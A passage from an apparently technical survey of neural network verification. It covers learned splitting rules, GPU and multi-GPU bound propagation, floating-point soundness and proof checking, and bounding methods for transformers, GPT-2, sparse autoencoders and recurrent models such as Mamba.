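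| Network | Queries | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, four layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

ABONN settled two to four times as many CIFAR-10 queries as breadth-first search, but slightly fewer MNIST queries. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weak evidence of how that verifier performs at its best, because α,β-CROWN relies on GPUs and the tests ran on an eight-core machine with 16 GB of memory.

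As expected, ABONN was faster at finding counterexamples on the two-layer MNIST network and no faster at proofs. On Deep it was also faster at proofs, which is harder to explain because every order produces the same tree for a true property if the splitting rule depends only on the subproblem. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the order influenced the splitting rule, but leave this for future work.

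Ren and colleagues save time by skipping subproblems. Bounds usually improve with every split along a path down the tree, so the verifier can fix several neurons at once and compute bounds after only some of the splits. If a path needs 13 splits before the bound proves the property, the verifier can find that point with eight bounds instead of 13 by checking after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 splits, then after 12, 14 and 13. A second version estimates how fast the bound is rising and jumps to where it should become positive, which can save further checks.

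The method relies on bounds rising steadily, but in α,β-CROWN they sometimes fall after a split. Ren and colleagues found that the bounds never fell on 97 to 99% of paths in four of their five test networks, and on 72% in the fifth. Across 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries, their method reduced average time by 17 to 30%.

### When training pays for itself

Swisa and Katz's agent saved 79 seconds per safety query compared with polarity, so the time saved exceeds the two hours of training after about 92 queries. It saved 21 seconds per robustness query, which raises the number required to about 350. Each test set contained more queries than required. The calculation assumes that the two hours include collecting the demonstrations.

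Lu and Kumar's model required far more computation. Each training example took about 200 seconds of strong branching, and they collected 23,881 examples for training and validation, or about 1,300 hours of computation. The model saved an average of 834 seconds per Base query, so it would need roughly 5,700 such queries to recover that time. Across all 2,216 test queries, it saved about 650 hours. A GPU bounding method would make collecting the examples much faster, but it would also shorten each query, leaving less time to save.

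Reusing one model on many networks would avoid training a new one for each, but there is limited evidence that this works. Wide and Deep differ from Base in size but share its dataset, layer type and training method. Lu and Kumar state that their model also assumes the same features and bounding method, and the comparison with FSB involved retraining it for a new bounding method. Swisa and Katz's safety agent worked across 45 networks, all with the same architecture. They trained a separate agent for robustness queries and leave transfer between architectures to future work. None of these experiments tested a learned rule on a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

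The networks in the 2026 competition are much more varied. Its regular track had 3,373 queries on 467 networks, or about seven per network, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. For a user with a similar mix of queries, a rule that saved 10% of the time would save at most 14 seconds per query on average. The user would need more than 500 queries to save the two hours that training took, even if a single agent worked on every network.

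No team mentions a trained splitting rule when describing the 13 verifiers in the competition. The NeuralSAT team, which finished fourth, cites the paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen but describes conflict learning, not reinforcement learning. ACT, which finished tenth, draws on both Fukuda and colleagues' tree search and Ren and colleagues' method of skipping subproblems.

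## What GPUs speed up and where memory runs out

Better splitting rules reduce the number of subproblems in a search. GPUs reduce the time each subproblem takes, which has made searches with hundreds of thousands of them practical. But every subproblem in a batch takes up memory. GPU arithmetic also rounds its results, while most proofs assume exact real numbers.

### Why bound propagation suits a GPU

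A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at the same time. Matrix multiplication uses these units efficiently, and CROWN consists mostly of matrix multiplications. At each step back through the network, CROWN multiplies a coefficient matrix by a layer's weights. Each row of the coefficient matrix corresponds to one bound and can be computed independently of the other rows.

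The rows can come from different subproblems, because a split changes the lines around a neuron but not the network's weights. In the small example, the verifier can bound the whole input square and both halves of the first split together:

| Subproblem | Coefficients of h1, h2 | Coefficients of x1, x2 | Constant | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
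| h1 off | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| h1 on | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

A single matrix product computes the third column from the second. A real verifier does this for hundreds or thousands of subproblems at once.

Linear programs are harder to run in parallel. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions, and each move depends on the one before. Different subproblems also need different sequences of moves, whereas a GPU works best when all its units follow the same instructions. Mixed-integer solvers have the same difficulty because they solve many linear programs during a search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete* that earlier verifiers built on the Gurobi solver could use only one CPU core effectively.

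Xu and colleagues showed that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear program it replaces, because its gradient steps also tighten the limits on inner neurons. The linear program has to keep those limits fixed, since treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear.

### GPUPoly

In 2020, Müller, Serre and colleagues adapted DeepPoly, the CPU method closely related to CROWN, to run on a GPU (*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*). Their verifier, GPUPoly, also reduces computation in two other ways.

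The first concerns convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer before. A full coefficient matrix would be mostly zeros, and versions built on standard GPU libraries ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly computes which patch each bound depends on and multiplies only those entries. For example, if a layer has 3 × 3 filters and the layer before it has 2 × 2 filters, each neuron in the later layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch one layer back and a 4 × 4 patch two layers back.

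GPUPoly also skips the neurons that a quick interval pass proves stable. How much this helps depends heavily on how the network was trained, because certified training, which makes a network's guarantees easier to prove, leaves few unstable neurons. The table gives the median time per image for DeepPoly on a 14-core CPU and for GPUPoly on one GPU.

| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Ratio |
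|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | ordinary | 8.3 seconds | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | ordinary | 271 seconds | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | ordinary | 15 seconds | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,000 | certified | 38 seconds | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | certified | 309 seconds | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

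Hardware alone can't explain a ratio of 68,000. On the same GPU, verifying a residual network with 558,000 neurons took 397 seconds per image after training against attacks and 16.9 milliseconds after certified training, even though the second test allowed pixel changes 16 times as large.

The largest network GPUPoly was tested on had 967,000 neurons in 34 layers, and verification took a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image. The network had undergone certified training, which often lowers accuracy. It correctly classified only 356 of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and GPUPoly proved 229 of those robust.

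Some methods were faster than GPUPoly but proved less. One GPU method, which used intervals to bound the values inside the network, took at most 0.3 milliseconds per image on the three networks with ordinary training but proved no robustness properties. GPUPoly proved 20,695 on the same networks.

### Branch and bound in batches

GPUPoly does not split the problem into subproblems, whereas Xu and colleagues computed bounds on GPUs inside branch and bound. In each round, their verifier splits a batch of open subproblems and bounds all the halves together. GPU memory limits the batch size, which they set at 400 for the Base network and 200 for the Wide and Deep networks. The verifier predates β-CROWN, so it still had to solve occasional linear programs to detect contradictory splits.

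The experiments compared the method with a verifier that solved a linear program for each subproblem, and both used BaBSR to choose splits. They also tested batching and slope tuning separately. The table gives average times in seconds, with a limit of one hour per query.

| Queries | Linear programs | Batching, slopes not tuned | Tuned slopes, no batching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
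| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 361 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Batching loose bounds was slower than solving linear programs, because the extra subproblems did little to improve the overall bound. With tuned slopes, batching made the search another 2 to 9 times faster. On the easy Base queries, the combined method used over four times as many branches as the linear programming method, but each branch took about 5 milliseconds instead of 0.9 seconds. The overall speedup ranged from 4.5 to 44 times and was smallest on the hard queries, 13% of which still timed out.

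Some of this gain came from the algorithm, since the new method was much faster than the linear programming verifier even on a single CPU core. But running it on eight cores was still far slower than running it on one core with a GPU, especially on Wide and Deep.

### Splitting a network across two GPUs

Most verifiers need all their data to fit on one GPU. Ladner and colleagues report that ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition ran on a machine with a single 24 GB GPU, and the other three used only CPUs. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large models to spread a network over two GPUs. They knew of no earlier use of either method for verification.

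#### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the calculation between GPUs. In the small example, one GPU could hold h1 and the other h2. The first would contribute 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 to the upper bound on y, and the second would contribute 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. Adding the two gives x1 + 2, the same bound that CROWN gives on one GPU.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested memory use on a network with 4,096 input neurons and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights take up about 4 GB. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, a single GPU needed 26.8 GB at its peak. With two GPUs, each needed 13.5 GB, almost exactly half as much.

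This result carries over to deeper networks only with a loss of precision. Computing CROWN's inner limits accurately would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval limits instead. Interval limits are exact in the first hidden layer, as they are for h1 and h2, so a network with one hidden layer loses no precision. With six layers, this substitution caused the shift of up to 792 in the output bounds.

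#### Sharded weights

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Before working on a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that each has the full matrix. Both then perform the same operations in the same order as a single GPU would, and afterwards delete the half they borrowed. In all eight tests, the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU.

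With layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, peak memory per GPU fell by 34 to 39%. Networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer saved almost nothing. The saving is smaller than with tensor parallelism because each GPU still holds all the coefficient matrices. With P GPUs, the earlier estimate of (d + C)·h² for d layers of width h and C coefficient matrices falls to

(d/P + 1 + C)·h².

The 1 is for the full weight matrix currently in use. For a four-layer network with one coefficient matrix, two GPUs would save 20% of the memory, and no number of GPUs could save more than 60%. The measured saving on four-layer networks was about 34%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin think some of that saving came from the sharded version avoiding other memory overheads in the software, rather than from dividing the weights.

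This method saves memory but not time, since both GPUs carry out the whole calculation.

### Why slopes fill the memory

Early tests of sharding in branch and bound appeared to show a 27-fold advantage. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to unequal workloads. The single-GPU version enlarged its batches automatically and pruned subproblems during each round, while the sharded version had both features switched off. They added a setting that made both versions process the same subproblems, and the advantage disappeared:

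| Batch size | Subproblems | Peak memory, one GPU | Peak memory per GPU, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |

Sharding slightly increased memory use here because the weights were already tiny. The network has six layers of 256 neurons, and its weights take up about 1.5 MB. Almost all the remaining memory holds α values, the slopes of the lower lines. The verifier stores a separate set of slopes for each subproblem in the batch, and each set has different slopes for each quantity the verifier is bounding. Based on the table, each additional subproblem takes about 0.37 MB, so four subproblems need about as much memory as all the network's weights.

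The α values can take up most of the memory even before the first split. A larger residual network for CIFAR-100 had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of α values. α-CROWN proved the property without splitting, but sharding the weights raised peak memory slightly, from 4,611 to 4,642 MB.

Adding GPUs to hold the weights therefore does little for branch and bound on networks of this size. Giving each GPU a full copy of the network and a share of the subproblems would make more sense. This would divide the α values too, and it would speed up the search because the subproblems are independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention earlier work that divided the search tree this way, and propose splitting the input set across GPUs as a next step.

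Dividing the tree among GPUs no longer helps if a single subproblem is too large for one GPU. The number of slopes (the α values) can grow with the square of the number of neurons, so a subproblem may exceed a GPU's memory well before the weights alone would fill it. The GPUs would then have to divide the slopes of one subproblem, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin also leave to future work. They tested at most two GPUs, and the competition offers little incentive to use more because none of its machines has more than one.

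### Rounding errors

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The order of operations can therefore change the result, since (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. GPUs divide long sums among many units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size.

Rounding makes the deployed network differ from the idealised one, and it can also shift the verifier's own bounds in the wrong direction. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

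#### Known failures

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that the complete verifier MIPVerify could only just prove robust. For such images, they found permitted changes that altered the running network's answer, although MIPVerify had proved that no such change existed. They also built networks for which CROWN gave wrong results.

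In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on numerical precision or the order of additions. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed some of this behaviour. They also proved that correct bounds on the idealised output can fail to contain the deployed network's output. Bound propagation can avoid this if the deployed system always uses the same known order and precision, and the verifier reproduces both exactly.

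Murray's results suggest that the danger comes mainly from networks that someone has tampered with. He tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. On three networks with ordinary weights, he found false certificates only for pixel changes of about two millionths or less, and a search at the usual sizes of change found none. After he altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the networks' accuracy barely changed, but the certifier wrongly certified at least 24, 204 and 370 test images on the three networks.

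#### The cost of sound rounding

GPUPoly accounts for rounding by replacing each coefficient with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens every sum to allow for different orders of addition. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic, and it means GPUPoly can't use the standard GPU matrix libraries. Müller and colleagues state that the resulting bounds cover every order of execution. Szász and colleagues dispute that any existing method achieves this, though they tested DeepPoly, the CPU version, and not GPUPoly.

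The extra width can also make proofs fail. Murray compared GPUPoly with his own certifier, which bounds how fast the margin can change and then subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. For each network and tool, the table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool proved robust.

| Network | GPUPoly, 64-bit | GPUPoly, 32-bit | Murray, 64-bit | Murray, 32-bit |
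|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 90.5% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 0.02% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 0.02% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

Neither tool lost any proofs when it accounted for rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, GPUPoly lost nearly all its proofs on four of the five networks, because it adds a rounding allowance to every product and these allowances compound through the layers. Murray's certifier adds only one allowance, to the final margin. The tools' absolute scores are not directly comparable, because GPUPoly had to cover a smaller input set and the networks were trained in a way that favoured Murray's method.

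Using 64-bit arithmetic throughout is not a general solution, because it doubles memory use and the proof then covers only a network that also runs in 64-bit arithmetic. Murray's networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. Many large models use 16 bits or fewer, and neither tool could certify anything at 16 bits.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on such code. Its benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and Murray reports that the verifiers solved few of the problems.

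The competition has also changed how it judges counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026, a counterexample overturns a proof only if it meets the input limits exactly and violates the property when run in one fixed software version. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the proof stands.

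### Checking proofs independently

A separate checker can catch errors in the verifier's arithmetic and code. Marabou can output a certificate containing its tree of splits and, for each leaf, a list of multipliers that combine the leaf's constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

In the small example, y = 2·x1 at the leaf where both neurons are on. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need y ≥ 2.5, but the input limits require x1 ≤ 1. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The checker only has to confirm this arithmetic and that the leaves cover every case. Neither check depends on how Marabou chose its splits or found the multipliers.

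The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program, which could itself have rounding errors and bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists. On two benchmarks, it took on average 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and check.

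This checker works only with Marabou, which runs on CPUs. A similar certificate for a GPU verifier could record the α and β values for each leaf. Any allowed values give a valid bound, so a checker could recalculate each bound once with safe rounding and skip the gradient steps. But β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 branches per query on Base, so these certificates could be very large.

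## Verifying transformers and language models

Most verification research has dealt with networks that multiply each uncertain value by a fixed weight. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also multiply uncertain values by each other, which makes their outputs much harder to bound. Even with better bounds, language models would be difficult to verify because many of the properties people want to prove about them have no precise definition.

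### What attention computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention layers then pass information between tokens. For each token, the layer takes these steps:

1. Multiply every token's numbers by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value.
2. Score each token by multiplying its key by the current token's query, number by number, and adding up the products.
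3. Convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function.
4. Add up all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

A transformer does this several times in parallel, with separate matrices for each "head", and then applies an ordinary feed-forward network to each token. It also normalises each token's numbers to keep them on a similar scale.

When the input can vary, the queries and keys both vary, so step 2 multiplies two uncertain numbers. Step 4 does the same with attention weights and values. In step 3, each attention weight depends on all the scores, so a verifier can't treat it as a function of one number, the way it treats a ReLU.

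### Bounding a product

Suppose a score is the product of the two quantities in the small example, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 range from −1 to 1. The product equals x1² − x2², so it lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of h1 and h2, both [−2, 2], so it gives the product a range of [−4, 4].

CROWN needs linear bounds, which means a flat plane above the product and another below it. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues supplied such planes in 2020, in what Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, describe as the first method for verifying transformers. If h1 lies in [l1, u1] and h2 in [l2, u2], then (h1 − l1)(u2 − h2) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the upper plane

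h1·h2 ≤ u2·h1 + l1·h2 − l1·u2.

The same argument with (u1 − h1)(h2 − l2) gives another upper plane,

h1·h2 ≤ l2·h1 + u1·h2 − u1·l2.

In the example, these planes are 4 + 4·x2 and 4 − 4·x2. Each one reaches 8, so either plane alone is worse than the interval bound, but their average is 4 everywhere.

Huang and colleagues let the verifier mix the two planes in any proportion and tune the mix by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. Shi and colleagues had chosen their planes to minimise the average gap from the true product. But both planes and every mix of them have the same average gap, so this criterion doesn't show which is best for a particular query. A second version of Huang and colleagues' method uses planes that touch a curved bound at a point the verifier can move.

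Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the planes by using ReLU. The lower of two planes a and b can be written as

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

This is tighter than either plane but no longer flat. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line of slope λ gives (1 − λ)·a + λ·b, which is a mix of the two planes. Verifiers can therefore reuse their existing ReLU techniques. One version of the method picks a single plane by a fixed rule, and the other tunes the relaxation. In the example, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a limit of 8, and a slope of 0.5 gives 4.

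No combination of these planes can give a bound tighter than 4, because the planes use only the separate ranges of h1 and h2. A tighter bound must account for h1 and h2 depending on the same inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with polynomial zonotopes, which can contain both noise symbols and their products. Multiplying out h1·h2 cancels the two x1·x2 terms and leaves x1² − x2². Each square lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is exact.

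The drawback is that multiplying two 100-term expressions can produce 10,000 terms. The verifier has to keep only the largest terms and replace the rest with independent errors, which loses some of the precision it gained.

### Bounding softmax and normalisation

For scores s1, …, sK, softmax gives token j the weight

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

Suppose there are three tokens, each with a score between 0 and 1, and their values are 0, 1 and 2. A token's weight is highest, at 0.58, when its own score is 1 and the others are 0, and lowest, at 0.16, in the opposite case. If the verifier treats the three weights as independent, they can all be 0.58 at once and add up to 1.73, although the real weights always add up to 1. The table shows how much this affects the bounds on the attention output.

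| Information used | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|
| Separate limits on each weight | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| The same limits, with weights adding up to 1 | 0.58 to 1.42 |
| Exact calculation from the score intervals | 0.64 to 1.36 |

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to do the exact calculation. If all but one of the scores are fixed, the output either always rises or always falls as the remaining score increases. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That still leaves 2^K combinations, but they proved that only K + 1 of them can matter:

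1. Sort the tokens by value, from lowest to highest.
2. Set the first m scores to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits.
3. Calculate the output for every m from 0 to K, and keep the smallest.

With three tokens, there are four candidates instead of eight. Their outputs are 1, 0.64, 0.73 and 1, so the minimum is 0.64. With 128 tokens, there are 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10^38.

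No method that uses only the score intervals and the values can give a tighter bound. But real scores depend on each other because they share a query, and the values may vary too, so the exact answer to this subproblem can still be a loose bound for the whole network.

Normalisation causes a similar loss. It subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. For the pair (x, −x), where x is between 1 and 3, the result is always (1, −1), because the average is zero and the standard deviation is x. Interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as independent, so it allows the first result to be anywhere from 1/3 to 3.

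Zhang and colleagues limit this error by using the fact that, before any final scaling, no number in a normalised list of d numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For the pair, this restores the correct upper limit of 1. In a test on a tiny two-layer transformer with inputs varying by up to 0.1, the output bounds had an average width of 4,481 when the verifier used neither this limit nor the rule that weights add up to 1. The rule about weights alone reduced the width to 656, the normalisation limit alone to 8.3, and both together to 7.6. When the inputs varied by a tenth as much, the width was only 1.1 without either constraint, and the normalisation limit made no difference.

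### Results on small transformers

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, which verifies transformers with zonotopes. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT was more efficient than Shi and colleagues' 2020 method but didn't prove stronger results.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on transformers with up to three attention layers, which classify sentences from the Yelp and SST datasets as positive or negative. For each query, they chose one word and let its embedding vary within a ball around its original value. They searched for the largest radius at which the verifier could prove the label stays the same. The table gives the average radius, measured in Euclidean distance.

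| Dataset | Attention layers | Radius with the 2020 planes | Radius with tuned mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 |
| SST | 1 | 0.466 | 0.468 |
| SST | 2 | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| SST | 3 | 0.271 | 0.279 |

For all three measures of the size of a change, the tuned mixes increased the average radius by 0.3% to 10%. On three-layer networks, a query at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the older planes. According to the paper's introduction, the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods can't, but the experiments support a weaker claim, that the new bounds gave a larger radius in more than 85% of cases.

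The proven radius on Yelp was less than half as large for three-layer networks as for one-layer networks, although they were equally accurate. Looser bounds may explain some of this, and the deeper networks may also be less robust. Huang and colleagues left out tests that change more than three words at once, because the radii would be too small to compare methods.

Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 queries on ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. They report tighter results than the 2020 method on most queries, especially from the tuned version, but longer running times.

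Vertex-Softmax has so far improved the verification of image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. On a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03, CROWN proved 20.3% of the correctly classified images robust. Using the exact softmax calculation raised this to 77.8%. For a network that distinguishes all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On selected small attention layers, the method was 30 to 100 times faster than α-CROWN and proved a similar number of properties or more.

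### From one layer of GPT-2 to the whole model

Zhang and colleagues applied polynomial zonotopes to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and whose small version has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. They let every number in every token's embedding vary slightly and checked whether the same token still received the most attention. The next table gives the percentage of cases they certified and the percentage in which attacks failed to change which token that was. No sound method can certify more than the second percentage.

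| Part of the model | Largest change | Polynomial zonotopes | CROWN | Intervals | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

The first-layer results come close to the ceiling, but by the second layer even polynomial zonotopes fall well short of it. Each case on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, took about 45 minutes.

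#### Sampled error allowances

The second-layer figures for polynomial zonotopes are not strict proofs. Zhang and colleagues certified nothing at GPT-2's second layer when they passed the zonotopes through one layer at a time. They therefore replaced all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation around the original input, plus an allowance for its error.

A formula gives an error allowance that is guaranteed to be large enough, but this allowance grows quickly with network depth. For three layers of a tiny test network, it was 125. Measuring the error at 30 sampled points and applying a safety factor of 1.5 gave an allowance of 0.06. The reported results use sampled allowances, with a safety factor of 1.5 for the small language model BERT-tiny and 2 for whole-model tests on GPT-2.

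Sampling can miss the worst case, just as testing can. With these safety factors, attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on the two models, which is encouraging but not a proof. The sampled allowances are small relative to the guaranteed ones, and the paper takes this as a sign that the sampled ones are conservative. That doesn't follow, since an allowance that is too small would also be below the guaranteed one.

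#### The largest model verified end to end

Zhang and colleagues used this method to certify a property of the whole of GPT-2 small, and they know of no earlier end-to-end result at that size. They tested whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when every number in the input embeddings changes by up to 0.002. For 45 of 50 inputs, they proved that the token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. For 20 of the 50, they proved that it stays ahead of every other token in the 50,257-token vocabulary.

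Strict results cover smaller models. Zhang and colleagues used a version of BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) that classifies sentences as positive or negative. After they replaced its activation function with a simpler one, α-CROWN proved the label stable for 80% of sentences, again for changes of up to 0.002. Liu and colleagues tested TinyBERT, whose smallest published version has about 15 million parameters. Like Zhang and colleagues, they checked whether a sentiment label stays the same when the embeddings of chosen words change slightly. TinyBERT appears to be the largest language model with strict end-to-end bounds.

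Duong, Le and Nguyen may have gone further with ZonoGPT, a September 2026 method aimed at large GPT models. Ladner and colleagues cite it in the competition report.

### Proofs about single layers of larger models

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff reached models with billions of parameters by verifying one layer at a time. They asked how well an interpretable replacement matches the part of the model it stands in for. Two kinds of replacement are common. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's internal numbers into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original numbers. A transcoder uses similar features to reproduce the output of a layer's feed-forward network. Researchers label the features and use them to explain what the model is doing.

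For each layer, the verifier subtracts the replacement's output from the true one and proves that no number in the difference exceeds a limit δ. The largest feature list has 131,072 entries, and carrying a full zonotope through that many neurons would need a huge matrix. Ladner and Althoff instead bound each feature with intervals, use those bounds to choose the linear relaxation, and then multiply together the matrices on either side of it, which gives a matrix only as wide as the model's own layer. For the sparse autoencoder of Llama 3.2 1B, this reduces time and memory by a factor of about 64. The whole study ran on a laptop with a 16 GB GPU, at a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer.

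The results cover different parts of each model:

| Model | Parameters | Attacked | Proven error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | autoencoder, transcoder | autoencoder, transcoder |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | autoencoder, transcoder | autoencoder |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | autoencoder, transcoder | autoencoder |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.8 billion | autoencoder | autoencoder |
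| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | autoencoder, transcoder | autoencoder |

An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, so the proofs for the four larger models concern the replacement and the range of numbers it receives. The verifier never bounds those language models' own attention or feed-forward calculations. The GPT-2 transcoder proofs do bound GPT-2's feed-forward networks.

The bounds were tightest in early layers. In one early layer of Llama, the median proven limit on the error after a single-word synonym swap was 0.23, while attacks reached 0.06. For whole-sentence rewrites, the median limit was 1.9 and attacks reached 0.19. The proven limits grew in later layers of all the models. In GPT-2, the errors found by attacks also grew, so loose bounds alone can't explain the increase.

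Retraining the autoencoder in GPT-2's layer 6 with the verifier's bounds in the training goal cut the proven error by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Even so, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20.

Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They ran a set of paraphrases through the model, recorded the values that reached each layer, and enclosed each layer's values in a box, so the verifier did not have to carry a set of inputs through the earlier layers.

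Ladner and Althoff propose joining such local proofs into one. If the proven output box of each layer fits inside the input box assumed for the next, the chain covers the whole model. At present the boxes don't fit. In GPT-2's layer 6, for example, the assumed input box is about five times too small, and enlarging one box can also enlarge those that follow. They suggest spending more time on each bound or retraining parts of the model to make it more robust.

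### Contexts of any length

Transformer verifiers work on inputs of a fixed length, and the computation grows with that length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this for some recurrent models, such as Mamba, which read one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size. Each number h in the state follows a rule of the form

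new h = a·h + u,

where a is between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on recent tokens. Suppose a is always 0.9 and u can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. If h starts at zero, it can never leave [−1, 1], because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. One interval therefore covers every possible length. In some other recurrent networks, the state rotates or mixes its numbers, and the wrapping effect can make the intervals grow without limit.

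Xie and Alanwar extend this to several layers and to a passage that repeats any number of times, with different small changes in each copy. When they trained with the certificate, small minGRU models kept most of their guarantees on one task and stayed above 80% accuracy, while two of three Mamba models fell below 78%. A version that covers every context made from a given set of tokens was informative mainly when the set contained one token.

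Attention has no such fading state, because each token has access to all earlier ones. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with running totals can compute attention exactly, then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states. The formal guarantees apply only to a restricted type of transformer.

### What to prove about a language model

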